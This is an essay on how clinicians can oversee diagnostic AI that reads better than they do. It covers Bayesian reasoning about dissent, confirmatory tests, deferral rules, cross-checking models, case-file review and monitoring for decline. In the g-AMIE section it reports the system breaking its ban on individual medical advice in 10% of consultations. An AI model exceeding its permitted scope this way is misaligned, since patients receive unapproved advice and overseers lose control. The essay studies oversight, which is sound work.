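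Averaging the two estimates gives both parties equal weight even if one is right far more often. It also ignores the extra support that agreement can provide. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present, and two independent readers, using different evidence, each raise that to 80%. Each reader's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%, but averaging leaves the estimate at 80%.

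Kempt and Nagel deny that an AI can be a peer. Two doctors who disagree can give each other reasons, and one may persuade the other. The AI cannot respond to a doctor's reasons or give its own in the same sense, so she can neither change its answer by arguing nor ignore it. Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a doctor can go ahead if the AI confirms her diagnosis but must ask another doctor if it contradicts her.

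Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the two physicians make the same mistakes. Suppose that, on a question with two possible answers, an AI is right in 95% of 1,000 cases and two physicians are each right in 85%. If all their errors are unrelated, the first physician and the AI disagree in 185 cases. Letting the second physician decide those cases brings overall accuracy to 96.5%, slightly better than the AI alone.

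But two physicians with similar training who look at the same scan will often make the same mistake. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, overall accuracy falls to about 92%, and patients would do better if the hospital accepted all the AI's answers. In this example, the rule beats the AI only if the second physician repeats fewer than about a quarter of the first one's errors. For a finding that no physician can see, the second will nearly always agree with the first, and together they will overturn the AI's correct flags.

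Following the rule also takes time. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a patient with a clot in the lung may be harmed while doctors wait for another opinion. Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule gives up some of the AI's efficiency, and they would not apply it where no doctor is available.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to question an agreement. Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the doctor and the AI may agree for different reasons and both be wrong. In the example with unrelated errors, both are wrong in only seven or eight of the 815 cases where they agree, but the number would be higher if they tended to miss the same things. Kempt and Nagel concede in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that a physician who sees the AI's answer first could also come to agree with it by reasoning backwards from it. They suggest software that responds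 only after she has made her own diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol. In their main example, a 75-year-old with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding has a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, would rather monitor the patient closely. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard about the patient's bad experience with blood thinners. PE-TER has neither piece of information. Dr Parker might also choose a third option, a short course of blood thinners.

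A compromise like that is often possible for a treatment, but a nodule is either cancerous or not. Doctors can disagree with an AI for too many reasons for one rule to suit every case, but a doctor looking at a nodule the AI has flagged still needs some way to judge how much weight to give her disagreement.

### What a clinician's dissent is worth

Suppose an AI looks for new clots in the lung scans of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have one. It flags 180 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, so 180 of its 220 flags (82%) are correct. A physician looks at a flagged scan and sees no new clot, but she reads these scans less accurately than the AI does.

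Her reading is evidence only to the extent that she rejects false flags more often than correct ones. Suppose she rejects 12 of the 40 false flags (30%) and 27 of the 180 correct ones (15%). She is twice as likely to reject a false flag as a correct one, but 27 of her 39 rejections are still mistakes. When she rejects a flag, the chance of a new clot falls from 82% to 69%.

Suppose the clinician has a scan from another hospital that the AI did not have. It shows that the patient had a clot in the same artery two years ago, and an old clot can leave a scar that looks like a new clot. Among the flagged patients, 10 of the 40 without a new clot have an old scan like this, but only 4 of the 180 with a new clot do.

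| What the physician has | Patients with a new clot | Patients without | Chance of a new clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's flag | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| The flag and her own negative reading | 27 | 12 | 69% |
| The flag and the old scan | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| The flag, her reading and the old scan | 0.6 | 3 | 17% |

The last row assumes that she rejects flags at the same rates in patients who have an old scan. These are invented numbers, but the calculation works for any fact the AI lacked:

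new odds = old odds × (share of correct flags with the fact ÷ share of false flags with the fact)

The AI's flag alone gives odds of 180 to 40, or 4.5, that it is correct. The old scan turns up in 2.2% of correct flags and 25% of false ones, so the odds fall to 4.5 × 2.2/25, or about 0.4, which is a 29% chance that the flag is correct. The old scan is much stronger evidence than the physician's own reading, and she could have found it without being able to read scans. A clinician can therefore have good grounds for disagreeing with an AI that reads better than she does.

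An extra fact is useful in this way only if it is more common among false flags than correct ones and is new to the AI. The patient looking well means little if many patients with clots also look well. If the software had already taken the old scan into account, the physician would be counting the scan twice, much as the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did with the X-ray. Clinicians will have fewer such facts to contribute as more AI systems read the patient's whole record.

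She will rarely have exact counts, either, and a doctor who dislikes a flag may give too much weight to whatever she knows. But even a rough estimate can stop her from treating a weak reason as a strong one. Here, 29% is too high to dismiss, because an untreated clot can kill. The old scan gives her a good reason to investigate further before treatment, but not to send the patient home.

### Is the AI an authority?

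The physician in this example treats the AI's flag as one piece of evidence. Treating the AI as an epistemic authority, or an authority on what to believe, would go further. On an account that Pozzi and colleagues take from the philosopher Arnon Keren, an authority's word gives others a reason to disregard the rest of their evidence, so the physician would have had to ignore the old scan. Pozzi and colleagues therefore want to drop the idea of authority for both the AI and the doctor, because a doctor who counts as the authority may ignore useful output from the AI.

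Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that an AI cannot be an authority in medicine, however accurate it is. They start from Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the method she has learned, not from any special access to the truth. She knows how to investigate a medical question and what counts as a good reason for believing an answer, so she can help a patient make sense of the evidence. In Kerasidou and Kerasidou's account, medicine looks for causes by forming and testing hypotheses, whereas machine learning finds correlations, which may hold only in the setting where the data came from. They conclude that AI should be one of the doctor's tools.

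They reply to London that doctors try to close, rather than simply accept, the gaps in their knowledge of causes, for example by running randomized trials. They say it may be practical to rely on something only because it works, but that is not a reason to think it true.

This answer is not very convincing for diagnosis. A randomized trial can show that a drug works without showing why, and as Kerasidou and Kerasidou acknowledge, evidence-based medicine ranks such trials above reasoning from mechanisms. A correlation can also be a good reason to believe a diagnosis. If 82% of flagged patients turn out to have a clot, a flag is evidence of a clot even if nobody knows which feature of the scan triggered the flag. Their argument is stronger for treatment, where the doctor needs to know what will happen if she intervenes. The pneumonia model that ranked asthmatic patients as low-risk shows how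 a correlation can mislead treatment decisions.

A colleague's judgement can also be opaque. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance may not be able to explain how. But it distinguishes her from a deployed model, partly because other doctors can question her and hold her to account. If the treating doctor mentions an old clot, a radiologist can look again with that in mind, while many AI tools cannot take in the new information.

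### Owning the decision

In a 2026 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend a role for clinicians that doesn't require them to be better than AI at diagnosis. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records, UVA Research News reports. But choosing tests, treatments and follow-up means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that this question has no single correct answer. Trials may leave out patients with several illnesses or difficult social circumstances, and a patient's goals may differ from the outcomes a trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

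The patient with a 29% chance of a new clot shows why accuracy doesn't settle such decisions. Treatment is worth its risks when the chance of a clot, p, times the harm of leaving a clot untreated is greater than 1 − p times the harm of treating someone who has none. If an untreated clot would do ten times as much harm as needless blood thinners, the doctor should treat any patient whose chance is above 1/11, or 9%. For a patient who bleeds easily, an untreated clot might be only twice as harmful as needless blood thinners, which raises the threshold to 1/3, or 33%. If both patients have a 29% chance of a clot, the doctor should treat the first but not the second, although the diagnosis is equally certain in both.

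Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about an AI that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. So Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may be justified in believing a prediction without yet being justified in acting on it.

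Parsons and Rodman see the clinician's role as taking on the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the result. They add that she truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will think about how to preserve their relationship if things go badly, and will weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

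This is a good argument for having a clinician decide with the patient what to do about a diagnosis. She can take responsibility for that decision without having worked out the diagnosis herself. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. Legal liability aside, it is harder to see how she could answer for the diagnosis itself. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* calls the principle that clinicians remain responsible "ethically strained" when they cannot realistically question the output.

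The argument doesn't show that clinicians catch the AI's errors. A stake in the outcome gives a doctor a motive to look carefully, which doesn't enable her to see what is wrong. A radiologist who will have to face the family if REDMOD is mistaken still can't see the texture that triggered its flag. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) also bases a human role on being answerable to patients, but he is writing about software that talks to them and largely sets aside AI that reads images.

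Making doctors answerable for their decisions could even make their review of the AI less accurate. Grote and Berens warn that doctors may decide defensively, because deferring to an accurate AI gives them a ready justification if things go wrong, while overriding it leaves them to defend their own judgement. The physician with the old scan might start blood thinners to protect herself, even if she thinks the patient probably has no new clot and the drug is more likely to harm than help.

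## How can a single case be checked without out-reading the AI?

The physician with the old scan could order an ultrasound of the patient's leg veins instead of rereading the lung images. Most clots in the lungs start in the legs, and a clot found there would usually call for the same blood thinners. A hospital can also use software to select which cases a clinician should read, use other models to check the answer, or hold back the AI's advice until a doctor has reviewed the case file.

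### Ordering a test that settles the question

EchoNext, an AI model developed at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian, screens ordinary electrocardiograms (ECGs) for structural heart disease, such as weak heart muscle or a faulty valve. Pierre Elias, who led the project, told Physics World that he has read more than 10,000 ECGs and still can't see in them what the model detects.

In a comparison using 3,200 ECG readings, EchoNext was right 77% of the time and cardiologists 64%, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. Cardiologists who saw its output reached only 69%. They did worse than the software on both sick and healthy patients, with a sensitivity of 65% against its 73% and a specificity of 72% against its 81%, according to AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025). They must have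 rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers to end up at 69%. As JUCM notes, the comparison used ECGs alone, whereas a cardiologist in a clinic would also have the patient's history and examination.

An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can usually show whether an EchoNext flag is correct. The cardiologist can watch the heart pump and see whether a valve leaks without knowing what EchoNext found in the ECG. The flag only has to be accurate enough to justify a harmless scan. A REDMOD flag, which was correct about 6% of the time in the earlier example, is harder to follow up because the next scan may also look normal.

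The FDA cleared EchoNext for roughly this use on June 8, 2026, four months after receiving the application, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The clearance documents, reproduced by Innolitics (2026), say that clinicians should not rely on EchoNext to make or confirm a diagnosis, or to rule out further investigation. They report a test on 102,219 patients in four US and Canadian health systems, all of whom had an echocardiogram within 30 days of their ECG. Sensitivity was 73.7% and specificity 75.2%. For every 1,000 such patients, the results would be roughly as follows.

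| | EchoNext flags | EchoNext clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 256 | 92 | 348 |
| No structural heart disease | 162 | 490 | 652 |
| Total | 418 | 582 | 1,000 |

If every flagged patient has an echocardiogram, the scans will correct the 162 false alarms but none of the 92 misses. About 16% of the patients EchoNext does not flag have the disease. The researchers could count the misses only because everyone in the test had a scan. In ordinary use, a negative output gives doctors no reason to order one, even though the FDA tells them not to treat it as an all-clear.

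Disease was common in this group because doctors had already wanted echocardiograms for these patients. In a lower-risk group, EchoNext would miss fewer patients but a larger share of its flags would be wrong. For example, its flags for a leaking valve are right 42% of the time if 16% of patients have one, but only 16% of the time if 5% do.

A negative output could also mean that a patient misses a test they would otherwise have had. *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* (2026) describes a model that identifies outpatients unlikely to need an echocardiogram, since more than 40% of first outpatient scans find nothing significant. Skipping those scans would free up appointments, but any patient the model wrongly cleared would lose the test that could have exposed the mistake. A hospital could scan a random sample of cleared patients to estimate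 how many were wrongly cleared, but this would not help those outside the sample.

A positive flag helps only if someone acts on it. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling the patients' doctors. EchoNext flagged more than 7,500. Over the next year, 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram anyway, and nearly three-quarters of those scans found structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan. The hospital estimates that scanning the other 45% might have found about 2,000 more cases, but that could be too high, since doctors presumably scanned the patients who seemed most ill.

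### Do patients benefit from the extra test?

The randomized evidence so far comes from other software that looks for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* describes a US trial in which primary care clinicians received an alert only when the AI's result was positive, and weekly email reminders if they didn't act on it. The reminders made an alert harder to ignore, but patients with negative results got no extra attention.

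*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined this trial with one in Taiwan and one in Nigeria, for a total of 37,467 participants. Screening with AI increased new diagnoses of low ejection fraction by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. In the US and Taiwanese trials, only 20% to 34% of the flagged patients who had an echocardiogram had the condition, so the scan showed that most of these flags were wrong.

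Doctors in those two trials found more disease without ordering noticeably more echocardiograms, apparently because they chose patients better. The Nigerian result is harder to interpret because everyone in the AI group had an echocardiogram as part of the study, so some of the extra diagnoses may have come from scanning more people. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the combined evidence as low in their summary table, partly because the clinicians knew which patients had AI results.

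Finding more disease hasn't yet been shown to save lives. In the Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 4.3% of patients in the AI group and 4.5% in the control group died within 30 days. A month is a short time to benefit from heart failure treatment, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither this trial nor the US one was designed to show such a benefit.

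EchoNext has its own trial, SAGE, in eight emergency departments. One participant was a 45-year-old man with worsening breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had flagged his ECG, and the follow-up echocardiogram showed advanced disease of the heart muscle. Six months later he had a heart transplant. His case shows how a confirmatory test can catch a diagnosis that clinicians missed, but only the full trial can show how often that happens and how many patients have needless scans. Another randomized trial, in Montreal, gives clinicians AI analysis of ECGs at the point of care (*Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva).

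### When the test isn't a good check

To decide whether a scan is worthwhile, a doctor needs to know roughly how likely the disease is, and an AI's score can be misleading. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a version released to the public, on 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Given one patient with structural heart disease and one without, it gave the sick patient the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 82% on its original test data. But its average score for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, while only 5% of the patients had it. A doctor who read that score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. The FDA-cleared version avoids this mistake by showing only whether a condition is flagged, but doctors then can't tell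 a borderline flag from a strong one.

The confirmatory test may also depend on AI. In a trial described in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026), cardiologists reviewing draft echocardiogram reports could not tell which ones AI had written. The AI drafts were about as accurate as human ones. An echocardiogram still provides different evidence from an ECG, and a cardiologist can look at the moving heart herself. But if she signs the draft without looking, only another AI has checked the first AI's finding.

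Some predictions can't be settled by any test done today. A positive result from PRESENT-SHD, another AI that reads ECGs, is associated with a two- to fourfold higher risk of later developing structural heart disease or heart failure, according to *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images*. If the patient's echocardiogram is normal, the positive result may be a false alarm or an early warning.

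Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve this. Suppose software estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart failure at 20%. Whether or not she develops it, the outcome is compatible with that estimate. To check the software's estimates, researchers would have to follow hundreds of patients with similar scores and see whether about a fifth of them developed heart failure.

### Deciding which cases a clinician should read

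Under a deferral rule, the AI decides some cases and a clinician decides the others. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns such a rule from past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case, but not the image or access to the AI's internal workings. It compares how well the AI and the clinicians did on past cases with similar scores, then sends each new case to whichever did better in that range.

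Suppose an AI clears every mammogram that scores below a certain threshold. The invented figures here show how human readers did on two groups of past mammograms that the AI would have cleared.

| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancers readers found | Healthy women readers recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| Far below it | 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 400 |

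Sending the borderline group to readers would find six more cancers at the cost of 40 needless recalls. Sending the low-scoring group would find one more cancer at the cost of 400. If finding a cancer is worth 20 needless recalls, the hospital should send readers the borderline mammograms and accept the AI's answer on the others. The general rule, where w is the number of needless recalls that one extra cancer found is worth, is to defer to clinicians at a given score if:

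w × (cancers clinicians find − cancers the AI finds) > healthy people clinicians recall − healthy people the AI recalls

The same rule works above the threshold, where the AI recalls everyone. There, clinicians can spare healthy women a recall but may dismiss real cancers.

A hospital may have very few past cancers at any particular score. For one US hospital, Dvijotham and colleagues had only 26 cancers to learn the rule from. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that each past case also counts a little towards nearby scores. Without smoothing, one unusual cancer could change the rule for every patient with a similar score.

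A clinician who receives a deferred case reads it without seeing the AI's output, so the AI's answer can't mislead her and the order in which they read doesn't matter. She also can't overrule the AI on cases that aren't deferred, which prevents her from wrongly overriding it but also from catching its errors.

On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC found as many cancers as the usual system, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. It reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Although it had no information about age, it sent more women over 70 to human readers, who did better than the AI in that group.

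The researchers calculated these results from decisions that readers had already made. Readers might perform differently if the AI handled most of the easy cases and they saw mainly doubtful ones. The rule may also need to be learned again from local data when it is used in a new place. When the researchers tested the AI on a US population it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell. Even so, a rule that CoDoC learned from local cases cut recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers as a single reader.

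### Why deferral failed for two tuberculosis systems

CoDoC did less well with tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide who needed Xpert, a laboratory test for the bacteria. Everyone's Xpert result was already known. All five systems outperformed the radiologists. For three of them, deferring some X-rays to radiologists still raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. For the two most accurate, deferral did not clearly improve on the AI alone.

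To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC advantages that no hospital would have. They let it defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges and learn directly from the cases used to test it. Even then, it barely improved on those two systems. There was almost no range of scores where the radiologists could add enough to improve the results.

The radiologists may still have been right about some X-rays that the AI misread. But a rule based only on the score can't pick out those X-rays if many others with similar scores are ones the AI reads better. Suppose radiologists are better at recognising old scars that resemble tuberculosis, and the AI gives scarred lungs scores from 0.2 to 0.9. Deferring everything in that range to the radiologists would also give them thousands of X-rays that the AI reads more accurately.

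Deferral also requires clinicians who are better than the AI on the doubtful cases. PulmoFoundation, the lung pathology AI, made all its errors on the cases where it was least confident, but even on those it did better than pathologists who saw its predictions. Sending those cases to the pathologists would probably have made the results worse. As the AI improves, there may be fewer doubtful cases where clinicians do better.

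A hospital could instead order another test in doubtful cases. If EchoNext gave a patient a score just below its threshold, asking a cardiologist to reread the ECG would add little, but an echocardiogram might find one of the 92 patients EchoNext would otherwise have missed. The maker would have to provide the underlying scores, and the hospital would have to pay for more scans.

### Asking other models

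A second AI can read as well as the first and check every case at little cost. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

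Physicians in the treatment group received a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a warning specific to each case. For the warning, three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy, and the physician saw the average as a number and a traffic light. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians in the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because a light that changes from case to case can direct physicians' suspicion where it is warranted, but the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. The physicians also received both halves of the design together, so the trial can't show how much the light contributed. The overall score also doesn't show whether they became better at rejecting wrong advice or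 more willing to accept correct advice.

The planted errors probably made the light look more useful than it would be in a clinic. The researchers had put those errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make them too. When a strong model gets a case wrong without a planted error, the case may have misleading features that cause the models checking it to get it wrong too.

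Suppose an AI and a checking model each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, and the clinician sees a warning whenever they disagree.

| | Unrelated errors | 60 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors with a warning | 90 | 40 |
| Correct answers with a warning | 90 | 40 |
| AI errors without a warning | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that an answer without a warning is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If the errors are unrelated, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 1.2%. If the models share 60 errors, the chance falls only to 6.5%. The checking model is equally accurate in both columns, so a hospital choosing a checking model would need to know which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. Different companies' models may share errors because they learned from much of the same medical literature, and two models that read scans may have learned from the same mistaken labels.

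A clinician can't tell from a warning which model is right. Half of the warnings in each column are about correct answers, so she still needs a test or other evidence. An average rating can also hide one very low rating. If three models rate a recommendation's accuracy at 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%, the same as if all three had rated it at 70%. Showing the lowest rating, or the reason for it, might be more useful.

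The checking model should also diagnose the case before it sees the first model's answer, since language models can be swayed by other people's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues' checkers rated a recommendation, which is quicker but may make them more likely to agree with it.

Checking may be easier when the question is whether a statement matches the record. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents write documents such as summaries for a tumour board, the meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment. The patients were synthetic, and some of their files contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter.

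With only basic system checks, 19.4% of attempts included at least one serious error. Adding fixed rules, such as checking that a cited report exists and is current, reduced this to 16.7%, although that drop could be due to chance. Also having a language model review each entry before it was saved reduced the rate to 13.2%, about a fifth lower than with the rules alone.

In one case, a CT scan unexpectedly found a clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the treating doctors. The file also held an older X-ray report of fluid around the lungs, which someone had already passed on by phone. An AI agent added the fluid to the CT summary and marked it as communicated, so a reader might have assumed that the doctors knew about the CT findings. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination, a check that required no medical skill.

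Errors of judgement were harder to prevent. When the files contained a misleading statement, the agents had usually opened the document containing it, whether or not they then made an error. Those that made errors had usually seen the statement but trusted it too much. The checking model could read the same documents, so it could make the same misjudgement. The safeguards also blocked many harmless entries, which made up about two-thirds of everything they blocked. An agent can revise a blocked entry in seconds, but a clinician who faced so many false warnings might start to ignore them.

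### Reviewing a case file before the patient gets advice

A hospital can also separate the AI's conversation with the patient from its advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a version of Google's conversational system AMIE. g-AMIE asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. It must not tell the patient what it thinks is wrong or what to do. Before the patient sees each message, a second AI agent checks it for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.

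After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that sets out what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both beside the full transcript, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient herself. She can do this at any time after the conversation, and can catch mistakes before they reach the patient.

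She can also check some of the work without being a better diagnostician than the AI. She can compare the note with the transcript and remove a symptom the patient never mentioned, or notice that a patient with chest pain should go to hospital today. One note in the study left out the likely need for hospital care, and making care more urgent was a common edit.

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same restriction on advice: 20 early-career primary care physicians, and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and communicated by text. A separate group of experienced physicians reviewed the files without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians then rated the results.

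After review, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the early-career physicians. It also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners considered important. But in 10% of consultations it broke the ban on individual advice, so the patient received advice that no doctor had approved.

The edits are the most direct evidence about oversight, because the raters compared the diagnoses before and after them.

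| Who wrote the file | Edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 6.7% of scenarios |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 20% |

The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The physicians did more good when they reviewed the work of the less accurate clinicians, as the break-even condition would predict. The damage was smaller for treatment plans. Some of the ratings may have been lower because the physicians often shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, sometimes deleting the reasons for its diagnoses.

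Sixty scenarios with actors can't establish how often this would happen in a clinic. The clinicians in the comparison weren't used to taking a history without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. Still, a physician who can freely rewrite the diagnosis seems to be a poor check on it, even with a transcript and plenty of time. A hospital could let physicians correct facts and make care more urgent, but require a test or a second opinion before they remove a diagnosis.

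Reviewing a g-AMIE file took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study, which is a modest saving. A hospital could save more time by having physicians read only the note, but then they might not notice what the AI had failed to ask. On average, g-AMIE covered only 64% of the important warning signs. If it never asks a patient with back pain about numbness or trouble urinating, which can mean that nerves in the lower spine are being crushed, the note may still look complete. The physician can find the gap in the transcript if she knows which questions to look for, but she has to contact the patient to fill it.

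## Can oversight move from the single case to the whole system?

The physicians who edited g-AMIE's files made its diagnoses worse more often than better. A hospital could still measure how often g-AMIE is right by following its patients and checking its diagnoses against the confirmed ones, which doesn't require anyone to read better than the AI. The difficulty is collecting enough confirmed diagnoses soon enough to act on them.

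### Testing the AI on local patients

A hospital can start by running the AI on scans or records from its own past patients whose later diagnoses are known, then comparing the results with the maker's figures.

Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built the Epic Sepsis Model to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which means that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it about 80% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an outside test found 0.63, when guessing would score 0.5. In that test, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics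 institute, that local validation should be "nonnegotiable".

Tests on past cases can't show whether the AI will work with the hospital's current scanners, missing data and delays. To find out, the hospital can run the AI on new patients and store its outputs where clinicians can't see them. Clinicians continue to diagnose unaided, so the hospital can compare their accuracy with the AI's on the same patients. It can also count the cases that the AI got wrong and clinicians got right, which is roughly the most errors they could correct as reviewers. These comparisons are much harder to make once clinicians have seen the AI's answers.

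Running the AI silently doesn't show how clinicians will respond to it. Patients also don't benefit from its correct flags during that time, as was the case when researchers ran EchoNext without telling doctors. A silent period should therefore last only as long as the hospital needs to decide whether to use the AI.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* of 25 US health system executives, 92% said they evaluated other companies' AI tools before using them. But their methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots, and a small pilot might not have caught the sepsis model's problems.

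### How many cancers it takes to notice a decline

Suppose an AI that reads mammograms finds 90% of cancers when a hospital installs it, but later finds only 80%. Among the next 20 women with cancer, the hospital should expect four misses instead of two. But an AI that hadn't changed would miss four or more about 13% of the time, so four misses are weak evidence of a decline.

The hospital can decide in advance how many misses will trigger an investigation, choosing a number that the AI would reach less than 5% of the time if its miss rate had not changed.

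| Confirmed cancers | Misses that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90% | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

A standard formula gives the approximate number of cancers needed for an 80% chance of noticing the fall:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

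The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of noticing the decline. The exact number of cases needed is slightly higher because misses come in whole numbers. Smaller declines take many more cases to notice, with a fall from 90% to 85% requiring about 250 cancers.

A small hospital could wait years to identify 100 cancers, including those the AI missed. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, 420 of the 53,043 women in the AI group had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the next two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). At that rate, a hospital that screens 5,000 women a year would see about 40 cancers annually. It would need two and a half years to screen 100 women with cancer, and up to two more years for doctors to find the last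 missed cancers. If the AI's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would have missed about ten more of those 100 cancers.

Checking subgroups takes even longer. If a tenth of the cancers occur in women with very dense breasts, the hospital will need 25 years to see 100 cancers in that group. Yet an AI could find 92% of cancers in other women and 70% in this group and still find about 90% overall.

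Twenty hospitals of this size could collect 100 cancers in less than two months by pooling their results. This would work well for detecting an update that made the AI worse at every hospital. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at one hospital with a new scanner, pooled sensitivity would fall only to 89.5%.

Hospitals can also watch for changes they can detect without knowing patients' diagnoses. If an AI that usually flags 10% of mammograms starts flagging 15%, a hospital screening 100 women a week would probably notice within a month or so. Tracking the flag rate could therefore reveal a faulty scanner, but it would not reveal the fall in sensitivity, which would remove less than one flag per 1,000 mammograms because so few of the women screened have cancer.

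Another method is to audit a random sample of the AI's all-clears. Having clinicians reread them helps little if the AI reads better than they do, so the sampled patients need a confirmatory test. In EchoNext's clearance data, about 16% of the patients it cleared had structural heart disease. If a hospital gave echocardiograms to 200 such patients chosen at random, it would find about 32 with the disease and could estimate the rate at between 11% and 21%. The same audit of 200 cleared mammograms would probably find no cancers, even if the AI had become much worse.

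### When to switch the AI off

Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, urges hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after they go into use.

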